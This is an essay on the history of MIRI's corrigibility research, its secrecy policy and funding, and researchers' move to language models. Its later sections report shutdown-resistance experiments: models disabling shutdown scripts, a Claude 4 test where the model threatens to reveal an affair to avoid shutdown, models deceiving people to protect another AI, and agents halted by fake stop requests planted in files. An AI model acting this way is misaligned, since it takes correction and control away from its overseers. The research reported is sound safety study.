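The agenda lasted about a year. By spring 2017 Taylor was working with Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat on a different question, whether an idealised method of prediction could give rise to subagents with their own goals. MIRI (2018) reported late that year that it had reduced its focus on the agenda during 2017 because the problems had proved "less obviously tractable" than its other research. The researchers had moved on to other projects, on good terms. They had presumably left the payroll, since their departure was the largest reason MIRI's 2017 spending differed from its forecast.

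The lapse of this agenda matters more for corrigibility than the later secrecy does. Carey had joined MIRI in September 2016, in a junior fixed-term post, to support Taylor's work on it. Of the formal corrigibility papers counted here, his 2017 paper was the last that MIRI paid for. Once the agenda lapsed, MIRI had no public project devoted to error tolerance and no researcher publicly assigned to it. A lack of money does not explain the lapse, because MIRI's income more than doubled that year.

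In *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), MIRI's senior staff said that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with broadly human abilities) would probably arrive sooner than they had previously thought. They also gave more weight to cases in which it would resemble current machine learning. This was a reason to continue Taylor's agenda, which was designed for those cases, but MIRI chose to look for an alternative to current machine learning. Its view of which problems it could make headway on seems to have influenced this choice more than its forecast did.

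### The new programme and the authors of 2015

MIRI began its new research directions in 2017 and described them in November 2018. MIRI (2018) traced them to ideas of Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares, the three MIRI researchers who co-wrote *Corrigibility* (2015). All three were still at MIRI, working on a programme whose details they would not publish.

Soares described three themes. The researchers were looking for new foundations for optimisation, the search for good solutions that underlies machine learning. They wanted these foundations to be as widely useful as gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, but easier to understand and control. They also wanted to find parts of reasoning that could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than researchers had yet put into a computer environment. Much of the work was programming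 in Haskell.

Soares said the new programme, like MIRI's older theory, aimed at "deconfusion", which he described as being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Mathematicians before Georg Cantor, for example, could not say coherently what happens when one adds 8 to infinity. In Soares's view, nobody could yet say coherently what it means to aim a powerful optimiser at a goal. He thought anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by the new work either.

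His long post mentions corrigibility mainly as a past achievement, in a list of problems that MIRI had been early to state. Among the open questions he raised, the closest to corrigibility was whether there is a reliable way to limit how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. A machine with such a limit might do less damage if its goal were wrong, but it would not necessarily accept shutdown.

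Money had some part in the change. MIRI had told donors in earlier fundraisers that it would open alternative lines of research if it could afford to, and Soares wrote that its recent financial success allowed it to pursue new approaches alongside the old one. The new work could also use more money, which gave MIRI a reason to prefer it as its income grew. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by finding a rare kind of mathematician, but it now believed that good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute.

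However, the dates suggest that the ideas came before the funding. Fallenstein had started the predecessor of the new programme around the end of 2015, about three years before the post, and Soares had been considering related approaches that same year. MIRI raised $1.58 million in 2015. Two years later, donors made it possible to pursue these ideas on a large scale, but the evidence does not suggest that the donors proposed them.

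The remaining author, Armstrong, stayed in Oxford. He was one of the research associates whom MIRI made paid collaborators after its 2015 summer fundraiser. MIRI also partly supported the collaboration between DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute on *Safely Interruptible Agents*, so it helped fund at least three of the seven formal papers published from 2014 to 2017.

After his 2017 paper with O'Rourke on indifference, Armstrong's published work turned toward how machines learn what people want. In 2018 he compared designs for AI systems that only answer questions, and argued that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to work out the preferences of irrational agents. In 2020 he wrote *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* with Jan Leike, Orseau and Shane Legg. By his own summary, it shows how an agent can manipulate the process by which it learns its goal, when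 it cannot, and how to convert a process that can be manipulated into one that cannot. The paper is closely related to corrigibility, since an agent that steers its own learning also steers its own correction, but it is about learning, not shutdown.

Armstrong, the most frequent author of the early papers, was still a MIRI research associate in 2020 and published throughout, so MIRI's nondisclosure policy cannot explain his change of subject.

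### Nondisclosed by default

In its 2017 strategy update, MIRI said that work on its new directions would stay private at least until late that year. Its main reasons were to reduce the risk of hastening AGI, which would leave less time for alignment research, and to spare its researchers from weighing the dangers of publishing each new result. It planned to reconsider in the autumn, but it withheld more and more, and in November 2018 it announced that most of its research was now nondisclosed by default. Results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety.

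Soares gave five reasons:

1. MIRI was in a hurry to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.
2. Half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which few physicists needed once James Clerk Maxwell had condensed their contents into equations.
3. Researchers would make progress faster if they did not have to write for a wide audience or defend their intuitions to it.
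4. Insights into alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about this.
5. Even when such worries turned out to be silly, it helped to postpone them. Researchers could share an idea with colleagues at once and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely.

Soares illustrated the fourth reason with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds, so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so nobody who discovered it would need to keep it secret. Probability theory was central to the discovery of modern machine learning, although one can build an image classifier without thinking much about it. Soares did not know which of the two a successful theory of alignment would resemble. He added that MIRI researchers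 had reported bolder and longer discussions at retreats where everyone knew that the ideas would stay private.

The second and fourth reasons are in tension, since ideas too confused to help an outsider are also unlikely to help one build a dangerous machine. Soares answered that nobody can foresee what an insight will lead to in five or ten years, so long delays were justified. The first reason, the need to hurry, matters most if AGI is close. Soares acknowledged that the fourth, the risk of helping AI developers, matters less in that case, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence them. MIRI's staff disagreed about how close AGI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it came soon.

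The fourth reason looks weak for corrigibility. A proof that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone limits what a machine does without making it more capable, so it resembles interval arithmetic more than probability theory. MIRI had published such work freely in 2014, 2015 and 2017. But the policy covered results on any subject by default, and the argument about lost research time applied to corrigibility as much as to anything else.

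MIRI expected its nondisclosure policy to have substantial drawbacks. The policy would make it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get useful criticism from outside, and persuade donors, who could no longer see the work. MIRI would also lose the chance to speed up other researchers' progress, and would have to bear the social and practical burdens of keeping secrets. Soares hoped to reduce the recruiting problem and was not very worried about the loss to other researchers, since most people in the field seemed to get little from MIRI's papers anyway. But he accepted that the policy would hamper cooperation with the few outsiders who cared about the same problems, and he considered this a real drawback. Holtman was the kind of outside researcher the policy could hurt.

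Soares wrote that these drawbacks were why MIRI had not adopted the policy years earlier. Since then, outreach had come to seem less like MIRI's special strength, and he described funding as "less of a bottleneck" than before. This is the clearest statement by anyone at MIRI that money affected what it published, but it supports only the claim that easier funding removed an obstacle to secrecy. None of the five reasons for wanting secrecy was financial, and the private work had begun in early 2017, before most of the new money arrived.

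### Income, spending and hiring

MIRI's accounts show how much easier funding had become.

| Year | Raised ($ million) | Spent ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.58 | 1.65 |
| 2016 | 2.29 | 1.75 |
| 2017 | 5.85 | 2.1 |
| 2018 | 5.1 | 3.75 |
| 2020 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

The spending figures for 2015 and 2016 are MIRI's stated budgets, and those for 2020 are its estimates from that December. From 2016 to 2018 MIRI took in about $5.6 million more than it spent.

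Cryptocurrency donors accounted for most of the jump in 2017. They gave roughly $2.5 million, about 42% of that year's total and about twice Open Philanthropy's payment, when Ethereum and Bitcoin were near a peak in price. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave $764,970. MIRI would have raised about $3.4 million without any cryptocurrency, about 50% more than in 2016.

These donors gave to MIRI as a whole, and many gave before it had explained its new programme, so they probably could not have steered it away from corrigibility. Their donations gave MIRI more freedom, which its leaders used for the research they already favoured.

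MIRI spent the money mostly on growth. It aimed to hire around ten new research staff in two years, most of them software engineers. It forecast a budget of $2.8 million for 2018 but spent $3.75 million. The extra money went to salaries, an office move, nine research interns, and workshops where computer scientists could learn about AI risk. MIRI also raised the pay of some existing staff, who had been earning well below market rates.

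In December 2019 MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff and that a ninth would start in February, bringing the research team to 20. It spent about $6 million that year, compared with the $3.5 million it had forecast two years earlier. The recruits included Edward Kmett, a prominent Haskell developer; a former OpenAI engineer who had worked on its game-playing bot; and Evan Hubinger, who studied whether a trained system might acquire goals that its trainers did not intend.

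The hiring target shows that MIRI thought it mainly needed programmers. None of the named recruits published a formal paper on corrigibility during these years. MIRI had three, or at most four, full-time researchers to write *Corrigibility* in the autumn of 2014, and it produced no paper on the subject when it had about five times as many.

MIRI continued to publish some research. Garrabrant and Abram Demski wrote *Embedded Agency* (2018), an introduction to the problems of an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), and Garrabrant published a new mathematical framework for agency in 2020. MIRI let its researchers use their own judgement about what to study, and some chose subjects they could discuss openly. Nobody there published a paper mainly about corrigibility after 2017. Secrecy alone could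 explain this gap only if someone was working on corrigibility in private. The public record contains no direct evidence of that, but MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of the whole.

### The programme fails

The first signs of trouble came in 2019, when Soares publicly reported that progress was steady but slower than expected. He had spent more time than he wanted clearing up his own confusions and had expected more exciting results by then, though he still thought they would come reasonably soon.

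In December 2020 MIRI (2020) announced that the programme had "largely failed". Soares meant that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it the focus of their own work. He could not say whether it had failed because of how they had carried out the research, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Part of the reason for the change was that they thought AGI might be close enough to make a slow approach as bad as a wrong one, and that it was better to look for something else.

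Some staff left as a result, some tried to rescue the work and others moved to different experiments. Soares still had some hope in the theory. MIRI also stayed pessimistic about nearly every other approach to alignment and said its next projects were unlikely to resemble those popular elsewhere.

A lack of money did not cause this failure. MIRI was spending more than ever, and it had already received about $6.4 million that year, so it felt secure enough to skip its usual winter fundraiser. The failure also did not cause the lull in corrigibility papers, which had begun about three years earlier. The statement concerned a programme of engineering and experiments whose details were secret, and it did not mention corrigibility. From the end of 2020, MIRI had money, experienced theorists and no main project, but it still did not return publicly to the shutdown problem.

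### What Yudkowsky and Soares concluded about corrigibility

They explained why in November 2021, in written discussions with researchers who were more hopeful about alignment. Rohin Shah, who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, asked Yudkowsky why he expected training to make an AI skilful but not corrigible. Yudkowsky answered that corrigibility is "anti-natural", meaning that it goes against the kind of reasoning that makes an agent effective.

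Soares had illustrated the idea with a planner that must get a laser beam across a room without fog scattering it. The ability that lets the planner foresee and avoid fog also gives it a reason to stop people from filling the room with fog. By the same reasoning, a capable agent would treat a person with a shutdown button as another obstacle to its goal. Yudkowsky therefore expected that an AI trained on safe, easy tasks would keep its planning ability on dangerous new tasks but lose its acceptance of correction.

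Part of his evidence was that MIRI had, in his words, "tried and failed" to find a sensible generalisation of expected utility to describe an AI that lets people shut it down but doesn't try to make them do it. People from outside MIRI had also tried at its workshops and failed. Utility indifference had failed to meet the same combination of requirements in 2015.

Shah was not convinced. He thought MIRI had always imagined corrigibility as imposed from outside on an agent with a different goal, and that one could instead give an agent a goal that makes it defer. His example was the Berkeley approach, which leads a machine to ask people questions and avoid irreversible steps. This behaviour follows from ordinary expected-utility reasoning, so an agent can have at least some of the corrigibility people want and still be effective.

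Yudkowsky replied that the machine asks questions only because people's behaviour is evidence about its goal. When it has learned enough, it stops listening and will not let anyone turn it off. This does no harm if it has learned the right goal, but nobody knows how to set up its initial beliefs so that it will. Soares argued that corrigibility is supposed to protect people who have failed to build the machine correctly on the first attempt, and that an agent that defers only while it is uncertain does not offer that protection. Carey had made much the same point with his 2017 example of a sign error.

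Shah accepted that the Berkeley approach does not help people survive such failures. He concluded that people wanted similar behaviour for two reasons, to survive mistakes and to help an AI find out what is good, and that he had treated them as one. But he did not accept that corrigibility is anti-natural. The argument about the Berkeley approach did not settle that question, because it showed only that one kind of deference fails to protect against mistakes.

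MIRI's failure to find a solution is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Corrigibility was a mid-level priority for a team of three to six researchers in 2015, and MIRI described the 2016 work as preliminary. Yudkowsky added that nobody else had found an answer either, but earlier that year he had not yet seen Holtman's partial solution of 2019.

In a 2022 forum discussion, Yudkowsky still thought corrigibility was a more realistic aim than its main alternative, building an AI that pursues what humanity would want on full reflection. He thought the alternative would be far harder to train into a dangerously intelligent system, but he also described training in corrigibility from safe examples as the central and potentially lethal difficulty of alignment. By then, neither he nor Soares was concentrating on his own alignment research. Their view of the problem's importance had changed less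 than their view of their chance of solving it.

These statements come too late to explain why MIRI's work on corrigibility stopped in 2017, because they are recollections that four years of other disappointments may have influenced. But they are consistent with what MIRI wrote in July 2016, when it first suggested that the problem might not be tractable.

In both sets of remarks, the reason given is that MIRI was short of ideas it believed in, and neither cites a lack of funding. MIRI had said in 2018 that it would fund, or help find funding for, any deep and truly new idea in alignment, and a staff member said again in 2022 that it would support any idea with even a small chance of helping.

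### From research to policy

MIRI announced in 2024 that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It had changed its strategy during 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released and politicians became more willing to discuss the danger of extinction. Its main aim was now an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. If governments would not agree to that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Unlike a solution to the older shutdown problem, this switch would work on companies and computing centres and would not depend on the machine's motives.

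Soares and Yudkowsky had taken a stronger position than MIRI itself, believing that people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence and should first find ways to enhance human thinking. Lisa Thiergart, a colleague who helped with the announcement, disagreed in a footnote, arguing that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium and long term.

MIRI kept a portfolio of research but did not try to enlarge its agent foundations team in 2021 and 2022. Readers of its June 2024 newsletter (MIRI, 2024) asked how Garrabrant and Demski would be paid, and one reply said that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research.

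### The unpublished work

Nobody outside MIRI can say how much of its private research between 2017 and 2020 concerned corrigibility. The three themes Soares described are broad enough to include it. He mentioned experiments on unusually deep alignment problems without naming them, and some of his colleagues hoped the programme would eventually help with the whole list of basic alignment problems. In 2021 Yudkowsky used "corrigibility" for a family of properties that included low impact and mild optimisation (a limit on how hard a machine pursues its goal). Work on limiting optimisation would therefore count as corrigibility research in his sense, but might not in the sense of the 2015 paper.

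Other remarks suggest that corrigibility was not the programme's main focus. Yudkowsky placed MIRI's attempts at the shutdown problem in its "earlier history", and Soares described the private project as a search for foundations that would replace gradient descent. Most likely, MIRI hoped the programme would lead to corrigibility but seldom studied it directly. This interpretation rests on a few sentences by people who were careful not to give details, and it could easily be wrong about what individual researchers did.

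MIRI's failures from this period are as hard to learn about as any successes. Its 2020 announcement did not say which designs its researchers had tried or where each had broken down. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum complained in *a quick list of some problems in ai alignment as a field* that for some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI attempted. The critic thought the secrecy understandable and noted that Yudkowsky had linked to some corrigibility papers he considered failures, but those papers were already public. Someone starting on the shutdown problem in 2021 could learn why indifference had failed in 2015, but not whether three years of better-funded private work had run into the same obstacle.

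*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a later account by a former staff member, describes a project that drew on symbolic AI, the older tradition of programming explicit rules of reasoning. Kwa's group wrote its own version of a standard algorithm for solving logic puzzles and read a few papers in the field. Kwa later concluded that the group's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists to yield easy discoveries, and would have left sooner if someone had pointed this out. In 2018, MIRI had expected to lose outside criticism of this kind.

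## Researchers move to work on language models

In 2020, the year MIRI gave up on its main project, researchers at OpenAI published two papers that changed what many people in AI safety wanted to study. Both were about language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next word of a text.

### The scaling results of 2020

In January, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed that language models improve in a regular way as they grow. They measured a model's errors by its loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. Their models had between about a thousand and a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. With enough text to train on, the loss followed a simple formula:

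L = (c / N)^0.076

The loss is cN^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, and a model ten times larger has a loss about 16% lower. Similar formulas held for the amount of text and computation, and some of the trends continued over a range of more than ten-million-fold. The proportions of the network mattered little by comparison. A developer could therefore estimate how much a larger model would improve before paying to train it.

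In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al.) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. The researchers gave it tasks in plain text, with no further training. On one set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% after seeing one example and 71.2% after seeing a few dozen. It still did badly on some tests of reasoning about sentences. But the researchers had trained eight models of different sizes, and the larger ones generally learned more from the examples.

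Neither paper dealt with shutdown, but together they made it seem more likely that powerful AI would be a larger version of an existing system. If so, researchers could learn about future systems by experimenting on current ones. They could also ask such a model questions in English, including whether it would mind being switched off.

### Models without a written goal

Formal corrigibility theory starts with an agent whose programmers have written down what it should value. Utility indifference depends on this, because the designer calculates the compensating term from two utility functions, one for normal operation and one for shutting down. OpenAI's researchers wrote no such functions for GPT-3, only a loss function that scored its predictions during training and had no role afterwards. If the trained model had a goal, it was encoded somewhere in the model's 175 billion parameters, and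 nobody knew how to find it and add the compensating term.

A developer can reward a model for stopping on command, but rewards shape behaviour only through examples, so the model may learn something other than what the developer meant to teach. Evan Hubinger studied the general form of this problem at MIRI.

Some theorists were also moving away from explicit utility functions. When MIRI asked its researchers for highlights of 2020, Abram Demski chose an essay arguing against utility functions and said it reflected a wider shift in agent foundations. Stuart Armstrong, who had written more of the early corrigibility papers than anyone else, chose an argument that many safety problems are about how an AI behaves outside the conditions covered by its training data. Armstrong had not joined a company, but he had reached a question that arises for any trained system.

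### Who moved

The table lists seven researchers who changed employers between the end of 2020 and the start of 2023.

| Person | From | To | Date | Earlier work related to corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI | Anthropic | December 2020 | None known |
| Chris Olah | OpenAI | Anthropic | Around the end of 2020 | None known |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI | Alignment Research Center | January 2021 | Essays, using his own sense of the word |
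| Jan Leike | DeepMind | OpenAI | Around the end of 2020 | Papers on how agents learn their goals |
| Buck Shlegeris | MIRI | Redwood Research | Mid-2021 | None known |
| Daniel Ziegler | OpenAI | Redwood Research | By October 2021 | None known |
| Evan Hubinger | MIRI | Anthropic | January 2023 | Theory of goals that arise in training |

None of the seven wrote any of the formal corrigibility papers counted for 2014 to 2021, so their moves cannot have directly taken away anyone who was writing them. Leike and Christiano came closest to the subject. Leike wrote with Armstrong in 2020 about agents that manipulate their own learning. Christiano had moved away from MIRI's approach before he began leading alignment research at OpenAI, where he worked from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

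Most of the researchers who wrote the formal papers stayed in theory or in universities. In 2020 Soares and Yudkowsky were at MIRI, Armstrong was in Oxford, and Laurent Orseau was at DeepMind, still writing with Armstrong. Dylan Hadfield-Menell is the nearest to an exception, as he later took a grant for work on truthful AI, but he remained a professor. The timing also suggests that language models did not cause the quiet years, since MIRI's last formal paper on corrigibility appeared in 2017, three years before GPT-3.

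Hubinger gave the fullest account of his reasons for moving. He had left OpenAI for MIRI about three years earlier, promising in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* to try to publish anything he thought posed no meaningful risk. In *Why I'm joining Anthropic* he wrote that things were "heating up", that language models were getting "quite scary" and that he wanted to be "closer to the action". He planned to divide his time between theory and experiments, and said the move reflected no particular change in his beliefs about AI safety. He kept an affiliation with MIRI, and his main criticism of it was that it set too high a bar for hiring. By 2024 he was leading Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team (AXRP, *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, 2024).

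Shlegeris left a project that was already failing. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Greenblatt, he recalls that MIRI had "kind of given up" on the main thing he had worked on there. He remembers few alternatives at the time beyond scattered academics and graduate students, whose supervisors seldom shared their concern about AI takeover.

Amodei's and Olah's reasons for leaving OpenAI were less clear at the time. A news item preserved on Scene Wiki says that they and others left "for poorly-understood reasons". According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a forum thread from that December and a later comment on it, about 90% of the people under discussion founded or joined Anthropic.

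### Three new organisations

Anthropic began in 2021 as a company that trains large models and studies their safety, and FTX's founders later invested in it. Its founders included Kaplan and McCandlish, the first two names on one of the scaling papers, and Brown and Mann, the first two on the other, so people who expected larger models to be better led it from the start. Hubinger thought Anthropic was doing some of the best safety work anywhere and admired its willingness to keep advances in AI capability unpublished, as MIRI also aimed to do. He added that its work on capabilities was undoubtedly increasing competition between companies.

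Christiano went in the opposite direction, from a company to theory. He left OpenAI at the end of January 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit where he at first worked alone on theoretical problems. He hoped to build a small team, and thought there was a good chance of large improvements that leading companies would adopt within a few years. The centre later tested models as well, and that project became METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, according to METR's *Paul Christiano*. A researcher with a strong record could therefore leave a language-model company for theory in 2021, but Christiano was studying how to train AI systems to do what people intend, not the shutdown problem of 2015.

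Redwood Research began in mid-2021, when members of another project dropped it to take up experimental safety research. By October it had ten staff, with Nate Thomas as chief executive and Shlegeris as chief technology officer. Its board included Thomas, Christiano and Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky. Open Philanthropy made its first large grant to Redwood that November. The group had therefore changed subject before the grant, but with Karnofsky on the board, Redwood's leaders would have known what he thought worth funding.

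For its first project, Redwood tried to stop a language model from continuing fiction with descriptions of someone getting injured. Contractors looked for passages that fooled the model, and Redwood trained it on those passages. The method made the model somewhat more reliable, and Redwood later apologised for presenting the results too favourably. Shlegeris blames the overstatement partly on pressure to look strong while competing with Anthropic for staff.

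In an online question session in October 2021, staff at Redwood Research said that they had no plans to do much theory themselves, but would be fairly surprised if anyone found techniques they could trust without more theoretical progress. They expected a shortage of good theory to be one of their main bottlenecks. In 2023 Redwood moved closer to the shutdown problem by studying AI control, which means preventing or detecting harmful actions even if an AI is working against its developers. Control assumes that an AI may have a motive to resist, which formal corrigibility theory tries to design out.

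### Numbers, pay and computing

In the October 2021 question session, a member of Redwood's staff guessed that about 100 people worked on alignment out of concern for catastrophic risks: 30 at specialised organisations, 30 at companies, 30 at universities and 10 independently. A year later, McAleese (2022), in *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, counted about 300 technical researchers. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours gave an average estimate of 196, with a range from 76 to 536. In a follow-up, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), McAleese estimated about 600. The methods differ too much to conclude from the figures of 100 and 300 that the field tripled in a year, and none of the estimates separates theorists from experimenters.

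With numbers this small, a new employer could hire much of the next generation. The Redwood staff member guessed that between 30 and 100 more people would start working on alignment if the right institutions existed. MIRI had been recruiting from the same pool. In 2018 it held eight workshops for computer scientists, after which one participant joined full-time and four became interns. Shlegeris had spent several years on outreach for MIRI and said the contacts he made there were useful for recruiting. In December 2021 Redwood brought about 40 people to Berkeley for three weeks of training in machine learning, and he thinks perhaps most of them now work on AI safety.

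If corrigibility theory lost anyone to language models, it was probably these newcomers. But MIRI was mostly looking for programmers, and no institution was advertising for people to work on the shutdown problem, so it is hard to say how many would otherwise have taken it up.

Pay also favoured companies. In 2018, MIRI had to offer interns more because engineers had better options. It spent about $170,000 on nine interns who stayed an average of two and a half months, or roughly $7,500 per intern per month. As a nonprofit, Redwood paid salaries but could not offer shares, and it was unsure how to pay enough to attract people outside the effective altruism movement. Shlegeris remembers a young trader at the Berkeley course who said he was unlikely to give up his salary for safety work. In hindsight, Shlegeris thinks a safety job at an AI company would have paid the trader more, and the trader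 now works in such a job.

Companies also had better models to study. Redwood's staff acknowledged in 2021 that safety research might require the latest technology, and that an organisation might have to develop it in-house. Ryan Greenblatt, who joined Redwood around the end of that year, recalls that the models it used in early 2023 were "very dumb", which made many experiments harder. Access to better models gave experimenters a good reason to join a company, but it mattered much less to theorists, who can prove theorems about shutdown without training a model.

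### Asking models about shutdown

With language models, researchers could score corrigibility. The simplest test is a question with two answers. *Less is Enough* (2026) includes instructions for generating such questions. In each one, a user describes a plan to shut down, delete or limit the model and asks for its reaction. In one answer the model accepts the plan, and in the other it objects or says it wants to stay active. The score is how often the model picks each kind of answer.

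In December 2022, Anthropic published tests of this kind that Hubinger had collaborated on. More training on human feedback made the tested models more likely to express a wish to avoid shutdown. Hubinger linked to this work when he called language models scary. However, the tests measured what models say, and a model can choose the answer that accepts shutdown and still interfere with a shutdown when it has the means.

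Later tests also score the advice models give. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a test in which a user is thinking of replacing an AI system, which may or may not be the model being tested. A model fails if it uses practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of the transition or the money already spent, to avoid shutdown. This is hard to judge because an honest adviser might raise the same objections.

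### Testing what models do

Once models could run commands on a computer, researchers could test whether they tampered with a shutdown. The best-known test is in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026). Ben Weinstein-Raun had joined MIRI's research staff in 2018, during its secret programme, so at least one recruit from that period later published on shutdown.

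Researchers had language models solve maths problems and run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the models received a notice that the next use of the command would shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it managed to keep answering problems, for example by disabling the shutdown script. They ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models interfered in up to 97% of trials even when told not to. Models were less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message.

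How often models resisted shutdown depended heavily on the wording of their instructions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, at first resisted 88% to 95% of the time. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%.

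A team at Google DeepMind ran a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times for each version. It applied a stricter standard, under which any response except immediately running the command counted as a failure. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* reports these rates of compliance:

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems, with no advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
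| Allow shutdown if a warning appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |

The team concluded that the model had been trying to finish its task and was confused about which instruction took priority. In a third of the first version's failures, the model's output raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. The team did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought this test was too sensitive to wording to detect one.

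Other tests have produced more elaborate resistance. Thorstad describes one in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers at two University of California campuses gave seven models a task that would lead to the shutdown of another AI. All seven acted to protect the other AI, using methods that included deceiving people and disabling the shutdown. The experiment is relevant to the 2015 requirement that an agent's helpers also obey shutdown commands.

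The widest shutdown test so far is *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took records of AI agents doing ordinary programming tasks, cut each one off partway through and inserted a request to stop. They tested seven models on 150 tasks, with six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. The agents could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their real operator.

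Resistance was much rarer than in the maths test. Models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 1.4% on recorded conversations with real developers, and 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents complete by typing commands. Some resisted after confirming the signature. When warned about its budget, Kimi K3 wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

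The researchers also tried requests without signatures, and hid fake requests in files that the agents read during their work. An agent failed if it stopped for a fake request. The table shows the results on Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Resisted, signature available | Resisted, no signature | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
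| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without signatures, the models that stopped most readily for genuine requests were generally also the easiest to fool. Turner and Holtman had disagreed in 2021 over whether an agent needs to recognise a legitimate button press or can simply stop at any press. The results give some support to both positions. A signature is a simple signal and it helped nearly every model, but if an agent stopped for any request, anyone who can edit a file could halt it.

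### Why theorists kept the problem

One reader replied to the DeepMind team that the results were what the theory predicts. The 2015 argument requires only a task that shutdown would interrupt, not a wish to survive, so it covers a model that disables a script to complete its maths problems. In the reader's view, the model's obedience to clear instructions shows only that it currently cares more about obeying than about finishing. The reader expected this kind of reasoning to grow stronger as developers train models on longer tasks, and doubted that developers could write an instruction against every harmful shortcut.

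Another participant answered that the experiment showed only a narrow version of the behaviour, in which a model avoids shutdown because it would interrupt a particular task, and gave no evidence that training had built in a general tendency. The first reader replied that the narrow version had always been the concern, since a more capable model would notice that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

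The problem does not depend on a written utility function. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who wrote *The Shutdown Problem* in 2024 and co-wrote *ShutdownMod*, proved a theorem about agents that merely have preferences. As Thorstad presents it, the agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or press it itself. Suppose the agent prefers carrying on to being shut down, and the chance of a press is 50% if it leaves the button alone and 10% if it tries to prevent one. Trying to prevent a press raises its chance of carrying on from 50% to 90%, so it will try if it always favours a higher chance of a better outcome. An agent that prefers shutdown presses the button for the same reason. Nobody has to have written the preference down, so the argument could apply to a trained model as well as to a programmed one.

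Among other things, the theorem assumes that the agent cares only about what happens as a result of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad points out that some natural solutions reject this assumption, and gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. He also thinks the usual informal argument leaves out an agent's other goals, which might include respect for what people want. He has doubts about the experiments too, because the maths test involved no serious harm and most of the resistance that remained after models were given clear instructions came from one model.

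Training might give a model a dislike of tampering, and then Thornley's conclusion would not follow for that model. But a developer would need to know that the dislike was strong enough to outweigh the model's motivation to finish its task, and some models in the 2026 tests kept working after verifying the order to stop.

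## The FTX Future Fund, February to November 2022

For most of 2022, Open Philanthropy was not the only large funder interested in AI safety. At the end of February, the FTX Foundation launched the Future Fund to pay for projects that might improve humanity's long-term prospects. According to the fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), it planned to distribute at least $100 million in its first year and could in principle have distributed $1 billion. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's main grants for technical AI safety research outside MIRI came to about $107 million over seven years. But the new fund's interests also included pandemics, economic growth and relations between great powers.

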